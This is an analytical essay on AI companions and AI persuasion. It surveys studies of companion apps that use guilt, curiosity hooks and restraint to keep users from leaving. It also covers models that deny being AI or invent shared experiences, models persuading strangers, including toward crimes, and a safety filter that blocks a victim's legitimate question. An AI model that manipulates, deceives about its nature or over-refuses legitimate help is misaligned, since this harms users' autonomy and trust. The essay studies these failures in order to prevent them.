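In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues ran trials with 3,532 participants. They made a model more or less relationship-seeking by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity and adjusting the pattern's strength. Participants found the more relationship-seeking versions appealing at first, but the appeal faded over a month, while signs of attachment and the intention to seek out AI companionship in future grew. Participants also came to see such a model more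 as a friend than as a tool. A month of regular use brought no detectable benefit to their psychological or social health.

Appeal and attachment peaked with a moderately relationship-seeking model and were lower with a very relationship-seeking one. An operator that makes an over-the-top companion slightly more restrained may therefore make people more attached to it. Operators that tune for user satisfaction would probably also end up near that moderate setting without intending to.

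*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial of ChatGPT by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers assigned 981 people to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. These conditions made little consistent difference. People who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end, and socialised less with other people. The researchers didn't assign the amount of use, so heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have used the chatbot more. ChatGPT also isn't a companion app, and the participants hadn't joined the trial looking for romance.

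Chen and Hiniker cite a 2026 randomised trial by Jiaming Jiang and colleagues, which found that for some groups an AI companion draws time and energy away from relationships with people. De Freitas's own earlier research found that talking to a companion relieves loneliness. Both can be true, because a conversation can make someone feel less lonely tonight without giving her anyone to call in a year. Companions probably comfort people in the short run, but nobody has shown a lasting benefit. The best evidence on attachment suggests that people can keep growing more attached to a companion after they have begun to enjoy it less.

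Such research may miss some of the people most attached to an AI. Several people whom Ma and colleagues approached asked their AI partner whether to take part, and declined after hearing the answer.

Designers can make a companion kind without making it seek a relationship. A kind companion listens, takes the user's side when she is right, and responds warmly when she has plans on Saturday. A relationship-seeking one says that it missed her, asks whether she loves it, and presents itself as the one who understands her. One young woman told her companion that she wanted to go out and meet people. It agreed that this would be good for her, then added that she would always have it until then. The operator could have removed that addition without losing anything that helped her.

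A few habits are easy for a checker to find in transcripts:

- A question at the end of every turn. People in good relationships let a conversation stop.
- Needs that the software doesn't have. One participant swore every morning that she loved her companion, and it kept doubting her.
- Comparisons with the people in her life. When one woman's parents opposed her going to a concert, her companion told her that they might not understand, and that it always would.
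- Invented shared experience. One man's companion claimed that its family, too, had disliked its being autistic. He found this a great help and thought the app worth the money.

The last is the hardest to forbid, because the false statement itself comforted him. The companion could have said that many autistic people describe the same thing, which is true and might have comforted him nearly as well. If he asked for a character with that history and knows it is a character, the companion can keep the story.

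### What happens at goodbye

De Freitas noticed that people often say goodbye to a companion instead of closing the app, and that the software can therefore detect when they are about to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) searched three sets of old conversations for 60 common farewells such as "gtg" and "ttyl". Between 11.5% and 23.2% of the conversations contained one. The share was higher in longer conversations, and exceeded half in the longest, so the most engaged users give this signal most often.

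They then audited six companion apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai, Chai and Flourish. GPT-4o played the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then sent an ordinary goodbye, 200 times per app, and the researchers classified the companions' 1,200 replies. They sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics:

- **Premature exit:** suggesting that she is leaving too soon.
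- **Fear of missing out:** hinting at something she will get if she stays.
- **Emotional neglect:** implying that leaving hurts the companion.
- **Pressure to respond:** asking questions that demand an answer.
- **Ignoring the goodbye:** carrying on as if she hadn't said it.
- **Restraint:** writing as if she can't leave without permission, for example by grabbing her arm.

The share of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai, 13.5% for Chai and zero for Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. The headline figure of 37.4% (374 of 1,000 replies) excludes Flourish. Including it lowers the figure to 31%.

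The researchers describe these as real farewells, but no human user sent them, although the apps' replies were real. The classification is also debatable, because friends often say "You're leaving already?" and few people would call it manipulation. Excluding every reply in that category still leaves at least 246 of the 1,000, or about a quarter. Companions used these tactics after only four exchanges, so they weren't reacting to a long attachment. But we can't tell from the audit whether the tactics came from training, from the operators' prompts or from the users who wrote many of the characters.

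De Freitas and colleagues ran three experiments to test whether the tactics work, and published their analysis plans beforehand. In the main one, 1,161 adults talked for 15 minutes to Jessie, a chatbot built on GPT-4. The software then told them to say goodbye. Jessie answered with either a friendly farewell or one of five manipulative lines, and participants could click a button to leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

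In a further experiment, 1,137 other people imagined using a companion app and saw either one of the same manipulative lines or a plain goodbye. Among other things, they rated how likely they would be to stop using the app, on a scale up to 100. The table shows the results alongside each tactic's share of the manipulative replies in the audit.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share in audit | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit the app |
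|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain farewell | – | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | 16% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint | 13% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | 20% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Premature exit | 34% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 21% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | 3% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

(The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.)

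All five lines kept people longer than the plain farewell did. The hook, in which Jessie mentioned wanting to say one more thing, had by far the largest effect. The paper reports that it increased messages by up to 14 times, a figure that is large partly because people hardly ever replied to the plain farewell. The hook added between three and four short messages and less than a minute and a half to the conversation.

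In the remaining experiment, with 1,160 people, the hook raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale but didn't change expected enjoyment, so enjoyment doesn't explain the difference. The hook worked just as well after five minutes as after 15. Some people seem to have stayed to object to the more aggressive lines. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative line, and in three-quarters of them the person said again that they were leaving. More than four in ten replied politely, and some reassured the chatbot that it had been good company.

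People resented restraint and emotional neglect the most. Both made them more likely to say that they would quit the app, criticise it to others and hold the company liable. The hook did none of these things, although people still rated it as more manipulative than a plain goodbye. Anyone who relies on complaints to find manipulation may therefore miss it. A company that trained its companion for longer conversations and penalised complaints would remove the restraint and keep the hook. *The Prompt* (HBS AI Institute, 2026), a later summary of the research, adds that curiosity is less likely to keep people talking if they notice the manipulative intent, which gives a company another reason to prefer tactics that nobody notices.

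These were short conversations with a stranger, and the experimenters chose the moment to leave. Guilt had no measurable effect, but few people feel guilty about leaving someone they met 15 minutes ago. The woman in the cancellation example has talked to her companion for months, so the plea might work much better on her, or she might be so used to it that it hardly works. The experience of one participant in Chen and Hiniker's study suggests it would work better. She had decided to delete her companion after an exam, but its farewell made her second-guess everything.

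### A clean exit

A companion's reply to a goodbye is one of the easiest parts of the product to specify, because the signal is clear and a good reply is short. The plain farewell in the experiment was a wish that people take care and have a peaceful day. A specification could read as follows.

1. When the user says goodbye, the companion sends one short reply and stops.
2. The reply contains no question, no new subject and no hint of anything unsaid. If she needs to know something, such as a train time she asked it to remember, the reply states it in full.
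3. It doesn't claim that the companion will be hurt, lonely or waiting.
4. It is as warm as the conversation before it.
5. The companion sends nothing further until she comes back, except reminders she has asked for. One participant's companion sent notifications asking why she was with a person and not with it.
6. When she does come back, the companion doesn't mention how long she was away, unless she does.
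7. If she has said something that suggests she may hurt herself, the companion can ask her about it directly and tell her where to get help. It may not use this exception to talk about anything else.

If the user tells the companion that their relationship is over, it should accept this, as Chen and Hiniker recommend. No character, even one written as tormented, may respond with a threat of suicide. If she wants to cancel her subscription, the companion should give her the link and take no further part in the cancellation. A plain page without a persona can then tell her when the payments stop, what the company will delete and when, and how to download her history first. Closing the account should be a separate choice, so that she can stop paying without deleting anything.

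This resolves the problem of the warning about her chat history. If the company keeps the history for a year after she leaves and lets her download it in one click, the companion has nothing to warn her about. The company loses renewals from people who feared losing their messages, but it was never entitled to those renewals.

### Do reminders and time limits help?

Many proposals for making companions safer start with a regular notice that the user is talking to an AI, and some governments now require one. The notice is useful to people who don't know this, but most companion users do. One man in Chen and Hiniker's study said that he and his companion both knew she was virtual, but he still felt she existed. A woman who was lonely on a trip sent her companion a photograph, and it recommended a restaurant, claiming to have eaten there on business. She knew it had made the story up, but it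 still made her feel less alone. A notice would give neither of them new information.

Users may be mistaken about more specific things. One participant asked her companion whether it would recognise her if it came into the real world. It said it would find her right away, and she concluded that it probably did love her. Another companion told its user that its existence was simply the truth and not something she had to believe in. A generic reminder is a weak remedy for statements like these, because the companion makes them during an intimate conversation, in answer to a sincere question. The operator should stop the model from making them and have it answer truthfully when asked, which is worth more than frequent unprompted reminders.

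Reminders might also do harm if they are abrupt. Lai and Cheon recommend occasional reminders and summaries of time spent, but they found that sudden, unexplained interruptions damaged users' trust the most. In one case the app withdrew the diarist's message during a flirtatious joke, and she felt humiliated. They advise waiting for a natural pause, giving the reason, and not implying that anything is wrong with the user. Their evidence concerns moderation on one Chinese app, not reminders, and none of these studies compared people who got reminders with people who didn't. So reminders are easy to add and reasonable for new users, children and anyone who seems confused, but a company shouldn't count them as protection against dependence.

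Time limits could more plausibly help, since dependence takes up hours that a person could spend on something else. The OpenAI and MIT trial, often cited in support of limits, linked heavy use to loneliness but didn't show that cutting someone's hours would make her less lonely. Limits also wouldn't stop a companion from manipulating people as they try to leave, which worked after only five minutes of use.

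A fixed limit can also cut people off when they most need a reply. A user of the Soul boyfriend said it mattered to her that she could get a reply at two in the morning, when nobody else would answer. Cutting her off then might send her to bed or leave her alone with whatever was keeping her awake, and the app can't tell which. Limits that she sets for herself are much easier to defend. She can decide during the day that she wants to stop at midnight, and at midnight the companion can remind her once and say goodnight. Any limit that users can pay to remove, like the daily message allowance that ran out during quarrels, charges them for more contact instead of protecting them.

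### When the operator changes or removes a companion

Some users lose a companion without choosing to. In the best-known example, Replika's users grieved after the company removed erotic role-play in 2023. Participants in Ma and colleagues' study lost their AI partners, or the versions of them they knew, to model updates and new safety restrictions. One woman learned that the creator of her partner's character had sold it. Expecting to lose him at any moment, she wrote a story to give him a proper goodbye.

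Even small changes can feel like losses if the user thinks of the companion as one continuous person. Lai and Cheon cite earlier research in which people whose companions lost their histories compared the loss to a lobotomy. These reports come from people who chose to talk about their loss, so we can't use them to estimate what share of users suffer or for how long. But the harm is foreseeable, and the operator has profited from the attachment that causes it.

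The operator should announce a change to a companion weeks ahead, explain what will be different, and let people keep using the old version for a while. Where possible, it should make the change optional for existing users. If a character's creator withdraws it, the platform can close it to new users at once and give existing users time to finish.

A companion service should also let departing users take a record of the relationship with them. Eleven of the 17 people in Ma and colleagues' study stressed keeping such a record, and many had saved screenshots or exported their chats. Only four of the 14 platforms allowed a full export. One man had moved his AI partner to another service but kept the old account because her old body there still felt like part of her. An export that another service can read also makes it easier for users to leave, which is probably one reason few operators offer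 it.

A company that discovers its companion threatens suicide when people leave has to stop this the same day. It should then change as little else as possible, tell users what it removed and why, and give them a person to write to. If a company must shut down completely, the companion's last message should be honest about the reason. A story in which the character dies or falls out of love would leave users grieving over something that never happened, or wondering what they did wrong.

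### What users object to

People who have AI partners often find this kind of advice condescending. They are adults, they know what a chatbot is, and many have tried the recommended alternatives. The diarist on Soul wrote that the AI boyfriend wasn't very clever but was respectful, whereas a man the same app had matched her with for a voice chat asked whether she was a pig for sleeping so late. Another user, who had lost her mother to suicide, found that the AI could keep listening when her friends couldn't. Some users rehearsed dating with the AI before trying it with people.

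These objections are strong against measures that restrict what a user may do. Forced breaks, compulsory reminders and bans on romance replace the user's judgement with someone else's, and there is little evidence that they help. There is a good case for them when children are involved or a user is in crisis. For other adults, operators should make them optional.

The objections are much weaker against measures that restrict the company. Users lose nothing they asked for when a company must let them leave without pressure, control the pace and edit what the companion remembers, and may not use their secrets to sell to them. They can still talk for as long as they like. Respecting users as adults is a reason to insist on these measures, because a companion that ignores "stop" or "goodbye" also fails to respect their choices.

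Some users want a clingy companion. They may enjoy a character who sulks when they leave, as they might enjoy a jealous lover in a novel, and adults should be able to switch that on. The app should describe the character's behaviour before they start, which would have helped the woman who had never read the book her boyfriend came from. Users should be able to end the scene with a word, and the sulking must never affect their subscription or appear in notifications. Some people who switch it on will be lonely, and a few will stay longer than is good for them. Banning the character would protect those few, but it would also take the character away from everyone who was only playing, and nobody yet knows how large either group is.

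## Protecting people whom an AI is used to persuade or court

An adult can consent to a clingy AI companion only for herself, not for her husband. Suppose the woman in the cancellation example keeps her subscription and asks the companion to help her win him back. The companion is then helping to persuade him, and he may never learn that software wrote half the messages he gets.

The safeguards described so far mostly protect the user, who sets the pace, edits what the companion remembers and can tell it to stop. They don't help her husband when she wants to use the companion to influence him. If a message persuades him by making him feel guilty, she will probably give it a thumbs-up, and he has no way to rate it. Her consent doesn't cover him either, since she can waive only her own rights. A shop's sales agent or a party's campaign bot raises the same problem, because its operator hears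 mainly from the client who is paying for results.

### How far an AI can move a stranger

The best evidence comes from four experiments with 6,923 people, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI, so participants were in much the same position as a target who doesn't know that software is involved.

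In the three experiments on opinions, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The AI persuaders raised agreement by about 13 points more than a non-political chat did. Most of the human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
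|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, with a tool that let them practise against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

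The coached debaters could see what the AI would have said at any point in their old conversations, but they improved by only about one point, which could easily be chance.

The AI seems to have won by supplying more information. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, its effect fell by 4.2 points, and it only tied with the coached debaters. Earlier work by the same group found that giving information was the most effective strategy for changing attitudes, and that the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was.

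Those claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did. Participants were also very bad at noticing falsehoods, as the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with how much participants thought their partner was making things up. We can't expect targets to protect themselves by thinking critically, so the operator has to check what its agent says. This is more urgent when training rewards a model for changing minds, because the model can learn to invent evidence, as the prosecutors in the courtroom game did.

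In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The experiment tested an AI and 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

These effects mostly faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. But the fading does little to protect a customer, because a sales agent has to persuade him only until he pays. The experiments also paid people to sit through a conversation that many would have ignored at home, and the sums were tiny. They are weak evidence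 about how a husband would respond, because he already has strong feelings about the person writing to him.

### An experiment on people who hadn't agreed

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who did not know they were in a study. From November 2024 to March 2025, according to Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025), they used dozens of accounts to post AI-written replies on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported that the accounts made more than a thousand comments. Some accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Another bot scanned users' profiles to help tailor the replies, according to Vice's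 *AI Chatbots Secretly Ran a Mind Control Experiment on Reddit*.

Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports the researchers' defence. They said that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rule against AI comments. They also pointed out that the users had asked for arguments against their views.

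That last point is the best part of the defence, but it doesn't show that the users consented. They had invited arguments from people, under rules that excluded AI, and nobody had asked them to be research subjects. The invented life stories made this worse, because someone who reads a survivor's account of abuse reasonably treats it as evidence of what abuse is like. The experiment also affected people who never read any of the comments, because everyone on the forum now has a reason to wonder whether other commenters are real.

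Research on persuasion can involve some deception without ignoring consent. Hackenburg and colleagues also withheld information from people about their partner, but those people had agreed to take part in a study. The forum's moderators told Retraction Watch that they are glad to help researchers who approach them first. If the Zurich team had asked, people might have behaved differently because they knew they were in a study. The moderators might also have refused, but that possibility is the reason to ask.

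The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but at first defended publication, calling the risks minimal. The researchers later decided not to publish, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025).

### Romance scams

In a romance-baiting scam, a stranger spends weeks becoming someone's friend or lover online and then steers them into a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in such operations, many of them trafficking victims whom gangs had forced to do the work. The interviews covered AI from late 2024, and all 34 people interviewed from then on said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. None described AI running a whole scam by itself, partly because forced labour was still cheaper.

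To test whether a model could do the trust-building part, the researchers told volunteers they would text two people for a week. One was actually an AI. The conversations stayed platonic, and the volunteers agreed to spend at least 15 minutes a day on each. On the last day, both partners asked the volunteers to install a harmless app.

The 22 people who finished the study trusted the AI more than the human (p = 0.007) and sent it most of their messages. About ten of them (46%) did as the AI asked, compared with about four (18%) for the human. Some participants were suspicious at times, but nearly all of them decided that the AI was a person, and one participant said afterwards that she couldn't believe her new friend wasn't real.

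The gap between the AI and the humans is less reliable than it looks, because the two recommended different apps and some people may have preferred one app to the other. The humans were university staff with six hours of training, not experienced criminals, and installing a free app is a much smaller step than handing over savings. Still, the study shows that a model could pass as a human friend for a week and get people to act on its advice.

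Gressel and colleagues instructed GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 to pass as human, then repeatedly asked each whether it was an AI. None disclosed that it was. Three commercial content filters failed to detect the scam in 250 AI-generated romance scam conversations. One filter flagged 18.8% of them, but only because it misclassified harmless remarks as other problems, such as harassment. Filters like these check for threats, insults or obvious fraud, and almost every message in the early stages of a romance scam is kind. A company would have to look at the whole conversation, because fast-growing intimacy followed by talk of investments is a much better warning sign than any one message.

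This study also deceived its participants, but they had agreed to take part knowing that the researchers couldn't disclose everything beforehand. The researchers told them the truth at the end and let them delete their data.

### When software writes the love letters

Most people who use AI in courtship aren't trying to steal from anyone. If a man has a chatbot correct his spelling before he writes to a woman on a dating app, he probably isn't deceiving her about anything that matters to her. If the chatbot writes that he is divorced when he is still married, he is deceiving her about something that may well be a deal-breaker, just as if he had typed the lie himself.

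Messages are harder to judge when every statement in them is true but the woman draws conclusions about the man from how they are written. Early on, she has little else to tell her whether he is funny, kind or paying attention. In the play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, Christian courts Roxane with letters that Cyrano wrote for him. She eventually tells Christian that she would love him even if he were ugly, because of the soul she has found in those letters, so her love depends on who wrote them.

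Whether it matters that a man used AI to write his dating messages may depend on the woman reading them. Bromwich and Millum's test, whether a lie controls the other person's decision, gives a workable rule. He doesn't have to disclose every borrowed phrase, but he can't deny using AI if she asks, or hide it if her profile says she won't talk to men who use it. If software has written most of what she knows about him, he should tell her before she relies on it for a serious decision, such as whether to sleep with him or lend him money.

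Jubb's defence of small lies is stronger when an AI helps someone write dating messages than it was for an AI companion. A shy man, or one writing in his third language, may need help just to get a first date, and the woman he meets will soon hear how he really talks. This justifies help with the opening messages much better than it justifies six months of ghostwriting.

It also matters whether the message expresses something he thinks. If he tells the chatbot what he admires about her and it improves the wording, she still learns what he admires, but if he asks it to come up with something, she wrongly believes she has learned something about him. Lindsey Hall, who suspected that ChatGPT had written her partner's reply about their relationship, at least noticed that it was cold, whereas a warmer reply might have hidden his doubts about her.

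A dating assistant should therefore ask the user what he wants to say and work from his answers. It shouldn't invent feelings, memories or shared interests, or carry on the conversation while he is asleep. It also shouldn't keep a file on the other person's insecurities. She may have told him about her last relationship, but that doesn't mean she agreed to share it with the company. These rules would make some messages clumsier, and some users would switch to a general chatbot without them.

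### Telling the target

An obvious remedy is to tell people when an AI has written a message. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* by showing 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants read that an expert AI model had written it, some read that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label.

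The arguments raised support by 9.74 points on average. Nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it, but their opinions changed almost exactly as much as those of people who saw no label. The difference was 0.11 points (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), so the label weakened the arguments only slightly, if at all. Older people, however, responded less well to the AI label than to the human one.

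*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment with a seemingly different result, in which people judged arguments to be significantly less persuasive when they were labeled as written by AI. But that experiment measured how persuasive people thought the arguments were, while Gallegos and colleagues measured how much arguments persuaded people, and the two can differ.

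These results concern factual arguments about policy, which readers can assess without caring who wrote them, whereas much of a love letter's meaning depends on its author. Gallegos and colleagues expect that labeling a message as AI-written would reduce its persuasiveness more if it were written in a personal, human-sounding way. They collected their data in July 2024, and public attitudes to AI may have changed since then.

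Labels are useful even though they hardly make an agent less persuasive, because they give people a chance to refuse the conversation. Someone who knows he is talking to an AI fundraising agent can hang up, ask for a person, or check its claims before he gives. So an operator should label its agents, but it shouldn't claim that a label makes persuasion safe.

When an operator's own agent contacts people, it can easily say at the start that it is an AI and whom it works for. It can also stop contacting someone permanently when told to. Models will deny being AI if instructed to, so the operator should have separate software check the agent's answer whenever someone asks whether it is an AI. But when a user copies an AI-written draft into her own email, she can delete any label, and the operator can do little about it.

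Limiting the length and speed of an AI's messages weakened its influence much more than a label did. An operator could limit its campaign agent to messages of about 50 words. Voters would lose some useful information, and the agent would still be about as persuasive as a coached debating champion. Few campaigns would accept the limit unless their opponents had to accept it too.

### Refusing the request

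A model can also refuse to persuade. The research organisation FAR.AI tests this by instructing models to convince someone of a position, such as that cake is better than pie or that he should join a terrorist group. In August 2025, many leading models readily tried to persuade another person to commit a crime, even though leading models almost always refuse direct requests for help with one.

*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, February 2026) repeated the test with newer models. The table shows how often each model tried to persuade someone of something plainly harmful, such as violence or child abuse.

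| Model | Attempts on plainly harmful topics |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Near zero |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Near zero |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (older) | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, low reasoning setting | About 90% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning setting | About 25% |

Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller model, made fewer attempts than Gemini 3 Pro. The results for GPT-5.1 and Claude show that developers can train a model to refuse such requests, but the results for Gemini show that a new version can undo the progress of the last one. An operator should therefore repeat the test whenever its supplier updates the model.

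The test counts attempts to persuade but doesn't measure whether they would work, since nobody could ethically try them on real people. Even the two cautious models refused only 15–20% of requests to argue for conspiracy theories or for undermining human control of AI. Refusing by topic also doesn't protect the husband, because a letter asking him to come home isn't wrong in itself. Whether it manipulates him depends on what it says and how many he has already received.

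### Victims and abusers describe the same tactics

A filter could look for manipulative tactics instead of forbidden topics. *Agentic Relationship Harm*, by Tan, Igarashi and Echizen (2026), tests this with 110 requests. In half of them, the user wants help manipulating someone, for example by keeping up a false identity or making the person emotionally dependent. In the other half, the user wants advice because she fears that someone is manipulating her.

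The researchers gave these requests to an AI agent built on a small model, Llama 3.2, which gave harmful help in 69% of the manipulators' cases. A general instruction to behave safely reduced this only to 60%, because the agent often softened its language but still helped with the same plan. The researchers then added a filter, in which a second model scored each reply for harm and tagged any manipulative tactics. The filter replaced the reply with a refusal if the scores were high or certain tags appeared. After that, the second model found no harmful replies.

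The count of zero harmful replies is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same model decided what to block and graded what was left. Another model did also find none. But the filter used the benchmark's labels to identify the manipulative users, and no real company has such labels.

When the researchers removed the labels, the filter blocked replies to 38 of the 55 manipulators and one of the 55 people seeking advice. She had asked whether her chat partner was being manipulative by saying that nobody else understood her. The agent correctly recognised this as isolating language, but the filter blocked its answer because the answer discussed isolation.

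A filter that looks for tactics can't reliably avoid this mistake. An explanation of how isolation works contains the same material whether the reader wants to escape it or try it. The two cases differ in who is asking and why, and a manipulator can easily pretend to be a worried victim. People can also find it hard to identify harmful help. Three human reviewers read 60 of the agent's replies and agreed almost perfectly on which were refusals, but much less on which gave harmful help.

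One wrongly blocked person in 55 may seem a small price, but it depends on who uses the service. Suppose that out of 1,000 people asking about a controlling relationship, 950 are victims and 50 are abusers. At the rates in this test, the filter would block about

$$950 \times \tfrac{1}{55} \approx 17 \text{ victims} \quad\text{and}\quad 50 \times \tfrac{38}{55} \approx 35 \text{ abusers},$$

so a third of the people it turned away would be victims. A rate based on one case is very uncertain, and the true figure could be much lower or several times higher. But a victim may have worked up the courage to ask only once.

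It would be better to judge a reply by what the user can do with it. Explaining why a remark is isolating helps a victim a great deal and gives an abuser little that he couldn't find in a self-help book. A ready-made message that isolates someone is useful only to the abuser. So the filter should be strict with drafts that the user could send to another person and lenient with explanations and safety advice. A victim who wants help writing "please stop contacting me" would still get it, because that message isn't manipulative. Some abusers will learn from the explanations, but that is probably worth accepting.

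The companion can use the same approach when the woman asks for help with her husband. It can help her write an honest letter about what she misses and what she would change, and make it easy for him to say no. It shouldn't draft a letter that invents an illness or uses their children to make him feel guilty. If she pastes in a reply in which he asks her not to write again, the companion should accept that answer and decline to draft another letter, however gentle. It can still talk with her about how much the answer hurts. But the companion has only her side, so if she never mentions his reply, it will keep helping her write to him after he has asked her to stop.

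## Testing for manipulation before and after release

An operator can instruct its AI companion not to draft another letter to a husband who has asked his wife to stop writing, but the companion may draft one anyway. To find out whether the companion follows its rules, the operator has to define the behaviour that worries it, test the companion on simulated users, run experiments with people, and keep monitoring after release. This order makes sense because simulated users cost little and can't be hurt.

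### Defining the behaviour

"Manipulation" is too vague a word to give a tester. Two sensible people can read the warning about the chat history and disagree about it, as the philosophers do. Testers need narrower descriptions, each with an example that counts and a similar one that doesn't. The taxonomy by El-Sayed and colleagues is a good source of candidates. For the cancellation, the list might begin like this:

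| Behaviour | Counts | Doesn't count |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt about leaving | Says it will be alone without her | Wishes her well |
| False urgency | Invents a deadline | Gives the real date on which her payments stop |
| Nagging | Brings up the deletion again after she has answered | Mentions it once and says how to download the history |
| Hiding what it is | Claims to be a woman when she sincerely asks | Stays in character in a story she chose |

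Two people should then label the same few dozen transcripts separately. If they often disagree, the definition needs work before a model uses it to grade thousands more.

The operator should also decide in advance what failure rate would stop a release, since a bad failure rate can start to look acceptable when the launch date is close. And it has to test the whole product, including its persona, memory and system prompt, not just the underlying model.

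### Turning a design code into test items

In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) turned a written code of conduct into a benchmark, a fixed set of test items for comparing models. The code has three principles: a chatbot should be open about not being human, protect users' relationships with other people, and not prolong conversations for their own sake. After consulting more than 30 psychologists and safety staff at AI companies, they broke these principles into ten requirements that can be checked by reading a single reply. For example, the chatbot shouldn't claim to have a body, flatter the user, or offer to replace their friends. These requirements are defaults, so an adult can still ask for role-play.

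The researchers then needed messages likely to make models break the requirements. They took them from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations whose users had agreed to share them. A small, cheap model filtered out most of the 1.4 million English conversations, and two stronger models checked the rest. Removing near-duplicates left 322 opening messages. The researchers found none that led ChatGPT to suggest moving the conversation to another channel, so they dropped that requirement. They added 647 messages by having models rewrite ones that had nearly qualified, keeping the topic and tone. Seven people who tried to pick the real message out of a pair succeeded only 29% of the time, so the rewrites at least look natural.

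Finally, three older models answered all 969 messages. Whenever one of them broke a requirement, that requirement became a check for that message. A message from a lonely user might have separate checks for flattery, for replacing her friends and for trying to keep her talking. There are 3,147 checks in all.

The researchers also kept back 229 real conversations in which ChatGPT's first reply was fine but a later one broke a requirement. They haven't published these, so developers can't train on them. The table gives the share of checks that some of the tested models failed.

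| Model | Opening messages | Longer conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 13.8% | 20.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.2% | 24.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 28.6% | 42.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.8% | 64.7% |
| GPT-4o | 39.9% | 37.5% |

Claude Opus 4.6 looks much worse in the longer conversations than in the opening ones, and an operator that tested only first replies would have missed this. The columns aren't strictly comparable, because a model has several chances to fail each check in the longer conversations. Even the two best models failed more than half of the checks on disclosing that they are AI to a user who seems to be treating them as a person. Extra time to reason didn't help, at least for Claude Opus 4.6.

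Claude Opus 4.6 also graded the replies. On a sample of 90, it agreed with human labellers 87% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with one another (89%). Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.71 between Claude and the labellers and 0.76 between labellers. In a second sample, agreement fell to 70% on flattery and on giving way to users who are wrong, two behaviours that matter a great deal for manipulation.

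When GPT-5.4 did the grading instead, every model's failure rate rose by 2 to 13 points, although the ranking hardly changed. An operator can therefore compare two versions of its companion if the same judge grades both, but the 13.8% figure for Grok 4.7 depends on which judge was used.

A companion that handles one goodbye well may fail when the same goodbye is worded slightly differently. Huang and colleagues rephrased 18 of the messages three times each without changing their meaning, and the verdict flipped in 22% of comparisons, about equally in each direction.

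The main weakness for companion apps is that the researchers sent each message with no system prompt. A model that behaves well that way may do much worse when it plays Mara and has instructions to be affectionate. Some violations, such as expressing emotion, may also be what an adult user asked for. Huang and colleagues don't claim that a single violation harms anyone. An operator should probably use their method more than their scores, by writing checks based on its own rules and applying them to messages that its users have agreed to share.

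### Longer conversations under pressure

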